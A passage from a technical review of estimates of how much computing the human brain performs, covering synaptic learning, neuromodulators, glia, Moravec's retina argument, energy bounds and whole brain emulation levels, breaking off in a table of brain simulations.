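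Carlsmith tentatively gives 3 to 5 FLOPs per update for rules of this general kind, and Sarpeshkar budgeted at least 10 per spike. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computing needed to run a network, because it adds a backward pass that takes about as much computing as the forward pass. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a factor of about two for the brain. Some more elaborate versions of gradient descent would take vastly more computing, but Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them, and Carlsmith found nobody who argued that it does.

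Nobody knows which learning rule the brain follows. Experimenters can reliably produce spike-timing-dependent plasticity in a dish, but direct evidence from living animals is limited. These amounts of computing are therefore examples of what learning might require.

### Synapses that keep more than one number

Many synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with repeated use. For instance, they weaken when they run low on transmitter. According to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, modeling these changes usually takes one to three extra variables per synapse. If a variable recovers exponentially, a program can update it once per spike instead of at every time step. Each update takes about 15 FLOPs, ten of them for the exponential, so three variables take about 45 FLOPs per spike. This is more than the 1 to 10 FLOPs that Carlsmith thinks would cover short-term changes, though a program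 could avoid most of this computation by looking up exponentials in a table.

Long-term memory may need more variables. A synapse that changes easily soon overwrites what it has stored, while one that resists change learns little. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a way round this in 2016, by giving each synapse a chain of hidden variables:

Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ(uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

The first variable, u₁, is the weight applied to incoming spikes. The equation also describes a row of beakers joined by tubes, where u is the level of liquid in a beaker, C is the beaker's width and g is the size of a tube. Beakers further along the row are wider and joined by narrower tubes. A single experience changes the level in the first beaker quickly, but flow between the beakers soon reverses most of the change. If the experience keeps recurring, the change spreads to the later beakers and lasts.

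Carlsmith guesses that such a model needs 2 to 30 times the computing of one with a single number per synapse, and stresses how uncertain this is. The low end comes from Kaplanis and colleagues (2018), who gave artificial agents synapses with 30 extra variables each. The agents forgot less of their earlier learning, and the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Updating one hidden variable takes about five operations by the equation above, so updating ten takes about 50. How often the program updates them matters much more than how many there are. The table shows the computation needed for a neuron with 10,000 synapses at one spike per second.

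| What the program models | FLOP/s if it updates only at spikes | FLOP/s if it updates every millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Passing spikes on | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 22,000 | 20 million |
| Short-term changes, three variables | 450,000 | 90 million |
| Ten hidden variables | 500,000 | 500 million |

All four together require about a million FLOP/s in the first column, which happens to match Hall's figure, and 620 million in the second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike for learning, which belongs with the first column. He considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate, and thinks the most obvious way the estimate could be wrong is if learning requires updates at every time step instead.

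The second column would apply if a synapse's state depended on something that changes continuously. For example, the calcium inside a synapse helps control whether the synapse strengthens, and the calcium level depends partly on the dendrite's local voltage. If that voltage changes unpredictably between spikes, a program can't skip ahead to the next spike. Even if a synapse's weight seldom changes, the synapse may have to track recent activity all the time, because that activity determines when the weight changes.

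But 500 million is surely too high for the hidden variables, because the later ones in the chain are designed to change slowly. If each changes half as fast as the one before it, and the program updates it half as often, the whole chain takes less than twice as much computing as its first variable alone.

### Slow changes to the cell

Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Carlsmith cites a study of adult mice in which 3% to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared, and as many formed, over two weeks. For a cell with 10,000 synapses, replacing 5% in two weeks means one replacement about every 40 minutes. Even if computing each replacement took a million FLOPs, the average would be about 400 FLOP/s. De Schutter, an expert he consulted, said that networks can rewire within tens of minutes, but a rate a hundred times higher would still require at most about 40,000 FLOP/s.

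A cell can also become easier or harder to excite as a whole, by changing its firing threshold or its mix of ion channels. A shifting threshold is one number per cell, so it adds almost no computation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might tune its ion channels as carefully as its synapses, and there are far more channels than synapses. Simulating this would take a lot of computation if the cell adjusted every channel separately. If it adjusts only the density of each type in each stretch of dendrite, the number is manageable. The rat cell that Beniaguev and his co-authors simulated, with 639 pieces and 12 types of channel, would have at most 7,668 densities to tune, which is fewer than the number of synapses on a typical cortical cell. Current techniques measure such changes very poorly, which may be why neuroscientists pay them little attention.

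### Chemicals that spread

Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of cells. More than 200 were known in 2008, according to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap. Many drift through the fluid between cells instead of crossing a single synapse. Simulations suggest that dopamine from one release can be detected up to 20 micrometres away, with a half-life of 100 milliseconds. A sphere of that radius contains about 23,000 synapses at the density Lennie used for the cortex. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes, reaches 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, a range that takes in about 170 to 1,300 neurons. Neuropeptides, larger molecules, can last for minutes and travel hundreds of micrometres.

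Most of these signals are slow to take effect as well as slow to arrive. Nearly all neuropeptides act through receptors that start a chain of reactions inside the cell, with effects that last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Neuropeptides are also released rarely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that one nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet.

A chemical signal that reaches many cells takes little computing to model if a coarse map of its concentration is good enough, because the program can calculate one value for many cells at once. A model that divides the cortex into cubes 0.1 millimetres wide would have about 40 neurons in each cube. Tracking 200 chemicals in a cube, ten times a second at 10 FLOPs each, takes 20,000 FLOP/s, or 500 per neuron. Cubes a tenth as wide, which might be necessary for dopamine, would raise this to 500,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

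Hall called a neuron's ability to respond to "a handful of global scalar variables" trivial compared with its pattern matching. He was probably right about the amount of computing, but there are many more than a handful of these variables, and plenty of them are local. They also matter a great deal to behaviour, because neuromodulators can make the same circuit produce quite different output. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador likewise told Carlsmith that global signals may be very important to how a model works without adding much to its computational burden.

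Eve Marder was more cautious about the argument that slow processes take less computation to simulate. She said that neuroscientists separate fast processes from slow ones partly because their experiments and models require it, but that the two interact in the brain. If a program had to update every slow variable as often as the fastest one, their slowness would no longer reduce the computation needed.

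### Glial cells

Richfield, replying to Hall, described glia as 90% of the brain and much slower than neurons. The 90% figure is out of date. Carlsmith cites more recent counts that put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, though it is higher in the cortex. Astrocytes, the star-shaped glia with the best evidence of a role in processing information, make up perhaps 20% to 40% of all glia.

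The second claim is mostly right. Astrocytes signal through changes in their calcium levels, which usually take seconds and can spread from cell to cell as a wave. But some respond about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons do, and they can detect activity at a single synapse. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that zebrafish astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are not working, then trigger a change in behaviour. That is clearly a computation, but adding up evidence over seconds takes very few operations.

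Carlsmith quotes an estimate that one human astrocyte may influence as many as two million synapses. If each synapse belongs to only one astrocyte, tracking the input to every astrocyte takes one extra addition per spike arriving at a synapse. If astrocytes and other glia needed as much computing per cell as neurons do, they would roughly double the total. A non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia would add less than that, but a process that uses very little energy can still be hard to simulate.

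### Gap junctions and electric fields

Gap junctions are channels that connect two cells directly, so that current flows between them in a fraction of a millisecond. They are the opposite of neuromodulators, fast and precise, and they are expensive for the same reason. The current through one is

I = g (V₂ − V₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages of the two cells and g is the conductance of the junction. The arithmetic is simple, but the current flows all the time, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. At three operations per millisecond, one junction takes 3,000 FLOP/s, as much as 3,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike per second at one FLOP. A cell with ten junctions would spend 30,000 FLOP/s on them, three times what it spends on passing spikes through 10,000 synapses.

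Carlsmith still doubts that gap junctions raise the total much, mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as rare and secondary. That is weak evidence, but a cell would need more than 300 gap junctions to reach a million FLOP/s at this time step. Modellers sometimes treat very strongly coupled cells as one neuron, which reduces the computing needed.

Neurons also affect each other through the electric fields they create. Chiang and colleagues (2019) cut a piece of hippocampus in two and found that a slow wave of activity could still cross the gap, unless they cancelled the field. The effect on any one cell is small. In one experiment it was under 0.5 millivolts, while a resting cell needs about 15 to reach its threshold, and in a living brain other constant inputs may mask it. We don't yet know whether the fields do anything useful there. Since they come from many cells and act on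 many cells, a coarse map might again be enough, but simulating the field in detail could take a lot of computing.

### Counting molecules

The much higher estimates start from the chemistry inside the cell. Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argues that a cell is itself a computer. Molecules bind to receptors on its surface, proteins inside switch each other on and off, and enzymes amplify the signal, each activating hundreds of molecules at the next stage. He means this literally, citing proofs by other researchers that chemical reactions can carry out any computation that a digital computer can.

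He then estimates the brain's speed at 10²³ calculations per second, or about 10¹² per neuron. He counts every protein as a small processor, with a billion proteins in each of 100 billion neurons, and assumes that a neuron which secretes hormones can influence a million others:

10¹⁷ proteins × 10⁶ neurons influenced = 10²³

Thagard's sum contains an arithmetic error. A billion times 100 billion is 10²⁰, not 10¹⁷, so his assumptions give 10²⁶ rather than 10²³. The sum also contains no rate, so it isn't clear why the result should be per second. The million is a guess about the reach of hormone-secreting cells, but he applies it to every protein in the brain. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap lists his 10²³ and his 10¹⁷ proteins without comment. Thagard presents the figure as conditional, and he doesn't think that models of the mind need to include the molecular level.

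His broader point, that chemistry affects thought, is well supported, but it doesn't follow that a program must track each molecule. By his figures a cell has about 10,000 kinds of protein, with an average of 100,000 copies of each. If the copies are well mixed, a program can store one concentration per kind. Updating 10,000 concentrations ten times a second, at 10 FLOPs each, takes a million FLOP/s. If every synapse has its own chemistry, with 100 kinds of molecule at each of 10,000 synapses, the total rises to 100 million FLOP/s.

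Bhalla (2014) gives a more careful estimate than Thagard's, and it is far lower. Carlsmith reports that it put chemical computation at about a million "computations per second" per neuron, most of it on timescales of seconds. If each computation takes one FLOP, that comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, the top of Carlsmith's range. However, imitating a chemical computation could well take more than one FLOP.

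Molecules might also store memories. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that he had yet to hear a convincing argument for any limit on how much a neuron can store. But simulating a memory held in the activity of a gene, for example, would mainly require more storage, and little arithmetic if the cell changes or reads it only every few minutes. Molecular detail would take a lot of computation to simulate if the reactions at each synapse did complex computation on the timescale of spikes. Bhalla notes that spike-timing-dependent plasticity requires the chemistry of a synapse to distinguish events only a few milliseconds apart, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

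## Estimates that do not model neurons

Every estimate described so far depends on how much of a neuron's biology a program has to include, and nobody knows how much that is. What Carlsmith calls the functional method avoids that question. It measures how much computing an existing program uses to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that amount up to the whole brain.

### Moravec's retina

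Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and programmers had already written robot vision software that does similar work.

The human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through three kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one small patch of the image, and Moravec treated its report as the detection of an edge or a movement. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

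1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is 1/1,000 MIPS, or 1,000 instructions per second each.

Moravec added that his figure is probably too low for simulating an actual neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed spikes a second. It applies to very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. By his estimate, a one-MIPS computer could replace a group of that size, but by Hall's it could replace only one neuron. Both estimates can be right, because Hall counted the inputs a cell has to process, while Moravec counted the steps a program needs to get the same result, and no part of such a program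 has to correspond to a cell.

Moravec offered some cross-checks, but they are weak. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. Computers had kept to about that ratio since the earliest machines, but they no longer do. The V100 graphics processor has about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, thousands of times less than that ratio would give. Moravec also noted that chess machines reached world-champion level with about 1/30 of his estimate of human computing power, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with 1/30 efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1/300 might have seemed just as plausible.

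### The debate of April 2000

Moravec's estimate started an argument on the Extropians mailing list, in the same thread as Clements's estimate for the Purkinje cell. Hughes (2000), in *Neuron Computational Requirements?*, complained that Moravec equated each neuron with a single transistor. That misdescribes Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second, but Hughes's main objections don't depend on it. He argued that the retina does only simple processing, and that the estimate leaves out the work of assessing what an image means and connecting it with the rest of mental life, including emotion. He also thought the chemistry inside neurons must matter, because drugs such as Prozac and marijuana affect thinking and mood so differently.

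Billy Brown (2000), replying under the same subject line, defended the functional method. He argued that if a program can do what a known set of neurons does, the amount of computing it uses is an accurate estimate of what is needed to replace them. Hughes objected that nobody had yet duplicated any such function. Brown pointed him to Moravec's retina argument, which had also appeared as a journal article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

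Hughes also cited a 1992 study in which an i860 processor took almost an hour to simulate a single firing of a Purkinje cell. Brown answered that by this reasoning, duplicating his old 8088 computer would take "vast oceans of processing power", because the physics of electrons in a semiconductor is so hard to simulate. He thought a detailed simulation might be worth doing for medicine or out of curiosity, but considered it irrelevant to how much hardware a human-equivalent AI would need.

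Carlsmith describes a real example of the gap Brown had in mind. A program that simulated the transistors of the 6502, an early microprocessor with a clock speed of about 1 MHz, ran at only about 1 kHz on a 1 GHz computer, so each simulated clock tick took about a million ticks of the host. A similar mistake is possible with the V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock speed of about 10⁹ Hz. Someone who didn't understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it can do.

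These examples don't show that neurons have a gap of this size, because more of what goes on in a cell may affect its output. Brown's rule is sound, but it requires knowing the whole function of the neurons, and Brown was too confident that Moravec knew this for the retina.

### What the retina does besides detecting edges

The retina also anticipates the motion of objects, signals when a flash is missing from a regular series, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. It adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, although the signals of its spiking cells can vary only by a factor of about 100. Moravec's rate of ten images a second may also be too low, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Processing 50 images a second would raise his estimate from 1,000 MIPS to 5,000.

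Some of these additions seem to need little computing. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a three-variable model can capture the biochemistry of adaptation to light. Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if edge and motion detection took as little computing as Moravec estimated but the remaining functions took 10,000 to 100,000 times more.

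Factors of that size come from neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural images. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at above 0.7, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8. The network uses about 20 billion FLOP/s to predict one cell. Most of that goes into the first layer, which all the cells share, so predicting 2,500 cells at once would take 22.4 billion FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell.

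Batty and colleagues (2017) used a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, on cells from primates. It captured about 80% of the variance that any model could explain. Each step of 0.83 milliseconds takes about 53,000 multiplications and as many additions:

106,000 FLOPs ÷ 0.00083 seconds ≈ 130 million FLOP/s

Carlsmith rounds the two results to 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per ganglion cell, while Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second. But a ganglion cell's output depends on other retinal neurons, and the retina has about 100 neurons for each ganglion cell. Averaged over all retinal neurons, the networks need 100,000 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron. The top of that range equals Hall's figure, if one instruction is equivalent to one FLOP.

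Unlike Moravec's programs, which only have to find edges and movement, these networks have to reproduce the cells' responses. They are also probably larger than necessary, as the seven-layer imitation of a cortical cell turned out to be. The researchers chose their size, and nobody has shown that accurate predictions require it. An efficient image classifier, running ten times a second on much larger colour pictures, needs about half as much computing as the salamander network.

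The networks may also do too little. They take small black-and-white inputs and have been given only a narrow range of images. They leave out adaptation to light, and they may need to reproduce correlations between cells as well as each cell's own response.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec estimated ten instructions per second for a neuron in the retina but 1,000 for a neuron in the brain because he scaled by volume. Retinal neurons are small and tightly packed, so a piece of retina contains far more neurons than an average piece of brain of the same size. Anders Sandberg objected to using volume and preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which gives only 1 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec replied that evolution can make neurons smaller without changing the total energy and material they use, so counting them can be misleading.

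Even the retina's weight is uncertain. In a later version of the argument, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, Moravec estimated that the retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and that the brain is 75,000 times heavier. Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that the retina weighs 0.4 grams, which reduces the ratio to about 4,000. The table shows Carlsmith's whole-brain totals for each way of scaling.

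| Scaled by | Brain compared with retina | Moravec's programs, instructions per second | Maheswaranathan's network, FLOP/s | Batty's network, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
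| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

If the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, Moravec's programs imply 10 to 10,000 instructions per second per neuron, and the networks imply 100,000 to a billion FLOP/s per neuron. The estimates therefore span eight orders of magnitude, even though this method was meant to avoid the uncertainties of neuron models.

All these totals assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. Hughes doubted this, with some reason. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does. It also has fewer connections, and signals mostly flow through it in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. But these differences don't necessarily mean that the retina does less computing per cell or per gram. Moravec thought that vision is so important to survival that evolution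 had probably packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, and Brown made a similar argument. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Meister didn't consider the retina particularly simple, since it probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

### Hearing, language and object recognition

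Other researchers started from different jobs. Ray Kurzweil (2005) used software by Lloyd Watts that imitates parts of the human auditory system, including the ability to tell where a sound comes from. Eric Drexler (2019) used two deep-learning systems, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 for transcribing speech and Google's network for translating one sentence a second. For each program, they guessed what share of the brain does the same job. The last column of the table divides their totals, as Carlsmith reports them, by 10¹¹ neurons.

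| Job | Computing for the program, per second | Share of the brain | Whole brain, per second | Per neuron, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10¹¹ calculations | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ | 1,000 |
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | 10⁹ FLOPs | more than 0.1% | 10¹² | 10 |
| Translating (Drexler) | 10¹¹ FLOPs | 1% | 10¹³ | 100 |

All three estimates are far below Hall's million, and Kurzweil's matches Moravec's. The agreement is weak evidence, because each estimate relies on a guess about the share of the brain involved. A program that transcribes speech also does only part of what a listener does, because it doesn't have to understand the words.

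Carlsmith tried the method on the visual cortex, where there is at least some physiological evidence for the comparison. Networks that learn to sort photographs into categories develop units that respond to edges and curves, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Researchers can use the activity in these networks to predict about half of the explainable variation in how neurons fire in several visual areas of the monkey brain.

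He started with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy and needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. At ten pictures a second, that is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. People recognise more categories and cope better with unfamiliar pictures, so he multiplied this by 10, 100 or 1,000. He then assumed that this task uses between 1% of the capacity of V1, the first visual area in the cortex, and 10% of that of the whole visual cortex. This gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, or 100 to 3 million FLOP/s per neuron.

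Both adjustments are close to made up, as Carlsmith admits. In one study of V1 in monkeys, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. For those neurons, it explained 28% on average. If an image network can predict half of that explained variation, it accounts for 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7%, of what V1 does. But the visual cortex also responds to an animal's movements and to where it thinks it is, and an image classifier does neither. Carlsmith compares estimating the network's share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and the share may be meaningless as well as hard to measure.

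More capable AI systems would not necessarily make this comparison easier. A model that transcribes, translates and describes pictures is even harder to match to a part of the brain because it does many tasks.

### A ceiling from energy

Physics offers a bound that requires no knowledge of either neurons or their functions. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of energy as heat:

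E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. Erasure reduces the number of states the memory could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered to make up for it. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

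20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) examined whether the brain's energy needs give reason to doubt that AI is feasible. The paper uses a minimum of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per irreversible operation, which gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. The energy figure is probably a slip, because it is what the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm in place of the natural one. The natural logarithm gives a limit of about 7 × 10²¹, roughly half as high, but the correction hardly matters for a bound this loose. Even the lower limit would allow each neuron 70 billion operations per second, or 70,000 times Hall's figure.

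*Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) assumes a power budget of only 10 watts for the brain and calculates a maximum of 3 × 10²¹ bits per second. It also proposes a minimum of 10¹² irreversible operations per second, which assumes that 10¹¹ neurons each switch state ten times a second and that everything else in the brain could run without erasing information. The maximum is about three billion times the minimum.

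#### From erased bits to FLOP/s

The ceiling applies to erased bits, so converting it to FLOP/s requires a further assumption about how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A computer at body temperature with the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. Current designs for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits, which reduces the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

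But the brain might not work this way. In principle, a computer can avoid erasing bits if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to explain the difficulty. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. But if it is made of steel, we can't work out from the mortar how many bricks would do the same job.

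Experts who spoke with Open Philanthropy differ on how seriously to take this. In *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought that nearly reversible processes could play some part in the brain's computation. One example he suggested was chemical reactions close to equilibrium, which might do something useful for less energy than Landauer's minimum per operation. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel expected the brain's computing to be far below the ceiling, because most of the brain's processes, such as cell maintenance, release heat but have nothing to do with computation. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert said that we are "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works.

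A better argument for an upper limit starts from how much energy neurons waste. By Lennie's figure, a spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Each molecule supplies about 25 kT of energy, so one spike uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ kT, nearly a hundred billion times the minimum for erasing a bit. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, so 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s should be enough to match it. That is 200 million FLOP/s per neuron, still far above Hall's figure, and it depends on Christiano's judgement about ATP rather than on a law of physics.

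### Communication

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how fast they move information, not by how fast they do arithmetic. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can search a large random network by following its links. If neurons are the points of the network and synapses are the links, each spike that arrives at a synapse follows one link:

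1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

In 2014 the best supercomputer on this test, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, already within the range. The test networks were much less connected than the brain, with an average of 32 links per point compared with several thousand per neuron. AI Impacts' estimate for the brain is simply the number of synaptic events per second, though it presents the estimate as relatively independent of those based on computation.

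The conversion to arithmetic is new. Eight leading supercomputers did about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, they would do 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 100,000 to 3 million per neuron. Hall's figure is within this range, but the ratio reflects the design of supercomputers more than that of brains. An Intel director quoted by AI Impacts said that manufacturers had made arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly predicted performance any more. Using the ratio from machines with so much spare arithmetic would overestimate the brain's computing power.

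Christiano compared the brain with a single V100 instead. Assuming about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that neurons send about 10¹¹ bytes per second over short distances and 10⁹ across the brain. The V100 moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the V100 is better than the brain at communication, it may be at least as good at computing, which would put the brain at no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 1,000 per neuron. Comparing memory gives a much higher estimate. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together could do 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

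## What brain simulations have required and reproduced

Researchers have simulated a worm's nervous system, a fly's whole brain, pieces of rodent cortex, and networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Because these simulations ran on real machines and researchers could compare their output with real animals, the results show what is difficult in practice, which estimates of FLOP/s can't.

### Eleven levels of detail

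The computing needed to simulate a brain depends mainly on how much detail the program keeps. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at the workshop that led to the report. An emulation, in the report's sense, is a model that reproduces the brain's relevant internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. The table gives the report's totals for a human brain running in real time. The per-neuron column shows these totals divided by 10¹¹ neurons.

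| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s, whole brain | FLOP/s per neuron | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Connections between regions | no estimate | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ | 50 |
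| 4. Spiking neurons | Each neuron's spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 10⁷ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in each compartment | 10²² | 10¹¹ | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also neurotransmitters and the small molecules of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also how proteins are joined together | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
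| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 10³² | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

A program at level 3 simulates 100 million groups of about 1,000 neurons each, rather than individual neurons. The groups have 10¹³ connections between them, and the program performs one operation per connection 100 times a second.

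The figure for spiking neurons doesn't match its own inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOPs per connection and 1,000 time steps a second, which gives

10¹⁵ connections × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 steps per second = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

and not the 10¹⁸ they list. Both numbers are above Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The main reason is that the roadmap updates every connection every millisecond. A program that updated a connection only when a spike arrived, about once a second, would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with the same number of connections and the same 10 FLOPs for each.

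The roadmap's electrophysiology figure is also generous. It assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, or 10,000 per neuron, and 1,000 FLOPs per compartment at every 0.1-millisecond step. The 639-compartment rat cell that Beniaguev and his co-authors imitated needs about 770 million FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ copies would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the roadmap's figure.

A program can stop at one of the upper levels only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details have no separate effect on the large-scale behaviour. A physicist can predict the light from a laser without following each atom because lasers have this property. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the flow accurately without simulating both. If the brain lacks scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulating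 it would be infeasible.

#### What the workshop thought

An informal poll at the workshop, held in Oxford in May 2007, asked how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about more abstract models, and two suggested that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, but that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and cell chemistry contribute.

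The poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe. The roadmap's acknowledgments list 13 participants, who had come to discuss how to emulate a brain. They included Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had published estimates of the brain's computing power, and Randal Koene, who had proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, according to *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014). People who doubted that the project made sense were less likely to attend. The participants were also asked what it takes to copy a brain, which could be far more than it takes to match a brain's abilities.

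### Networks as large as a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete survey of what researchers have built since then. The table lists five of the simulations it describes.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine and speed | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain Project, rat cortex | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Compartmental | Blue Brain 5 supercomputer | Spontaneous activity and responses to whisker movements |
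| Yamazaki and colleagues, human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | K computer, 578 times slower than real time | Firing rates at rest and during a reflex eye movement |
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time | Brain-scan signals and people's ratings of pictures |
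| BAAIWorm, *C. elegans* | 136 | Strengths fitted to recordings | Compartmental | Body and surroundings run in real time | Zigzag crawling guided by a chemical |
| Shiu and colleagues, fruit fly brain | 127,400 | Over 50 million | Integrate-and-fire | One modern graphics processor is enough | Responses in the feeding and grooming circuits |

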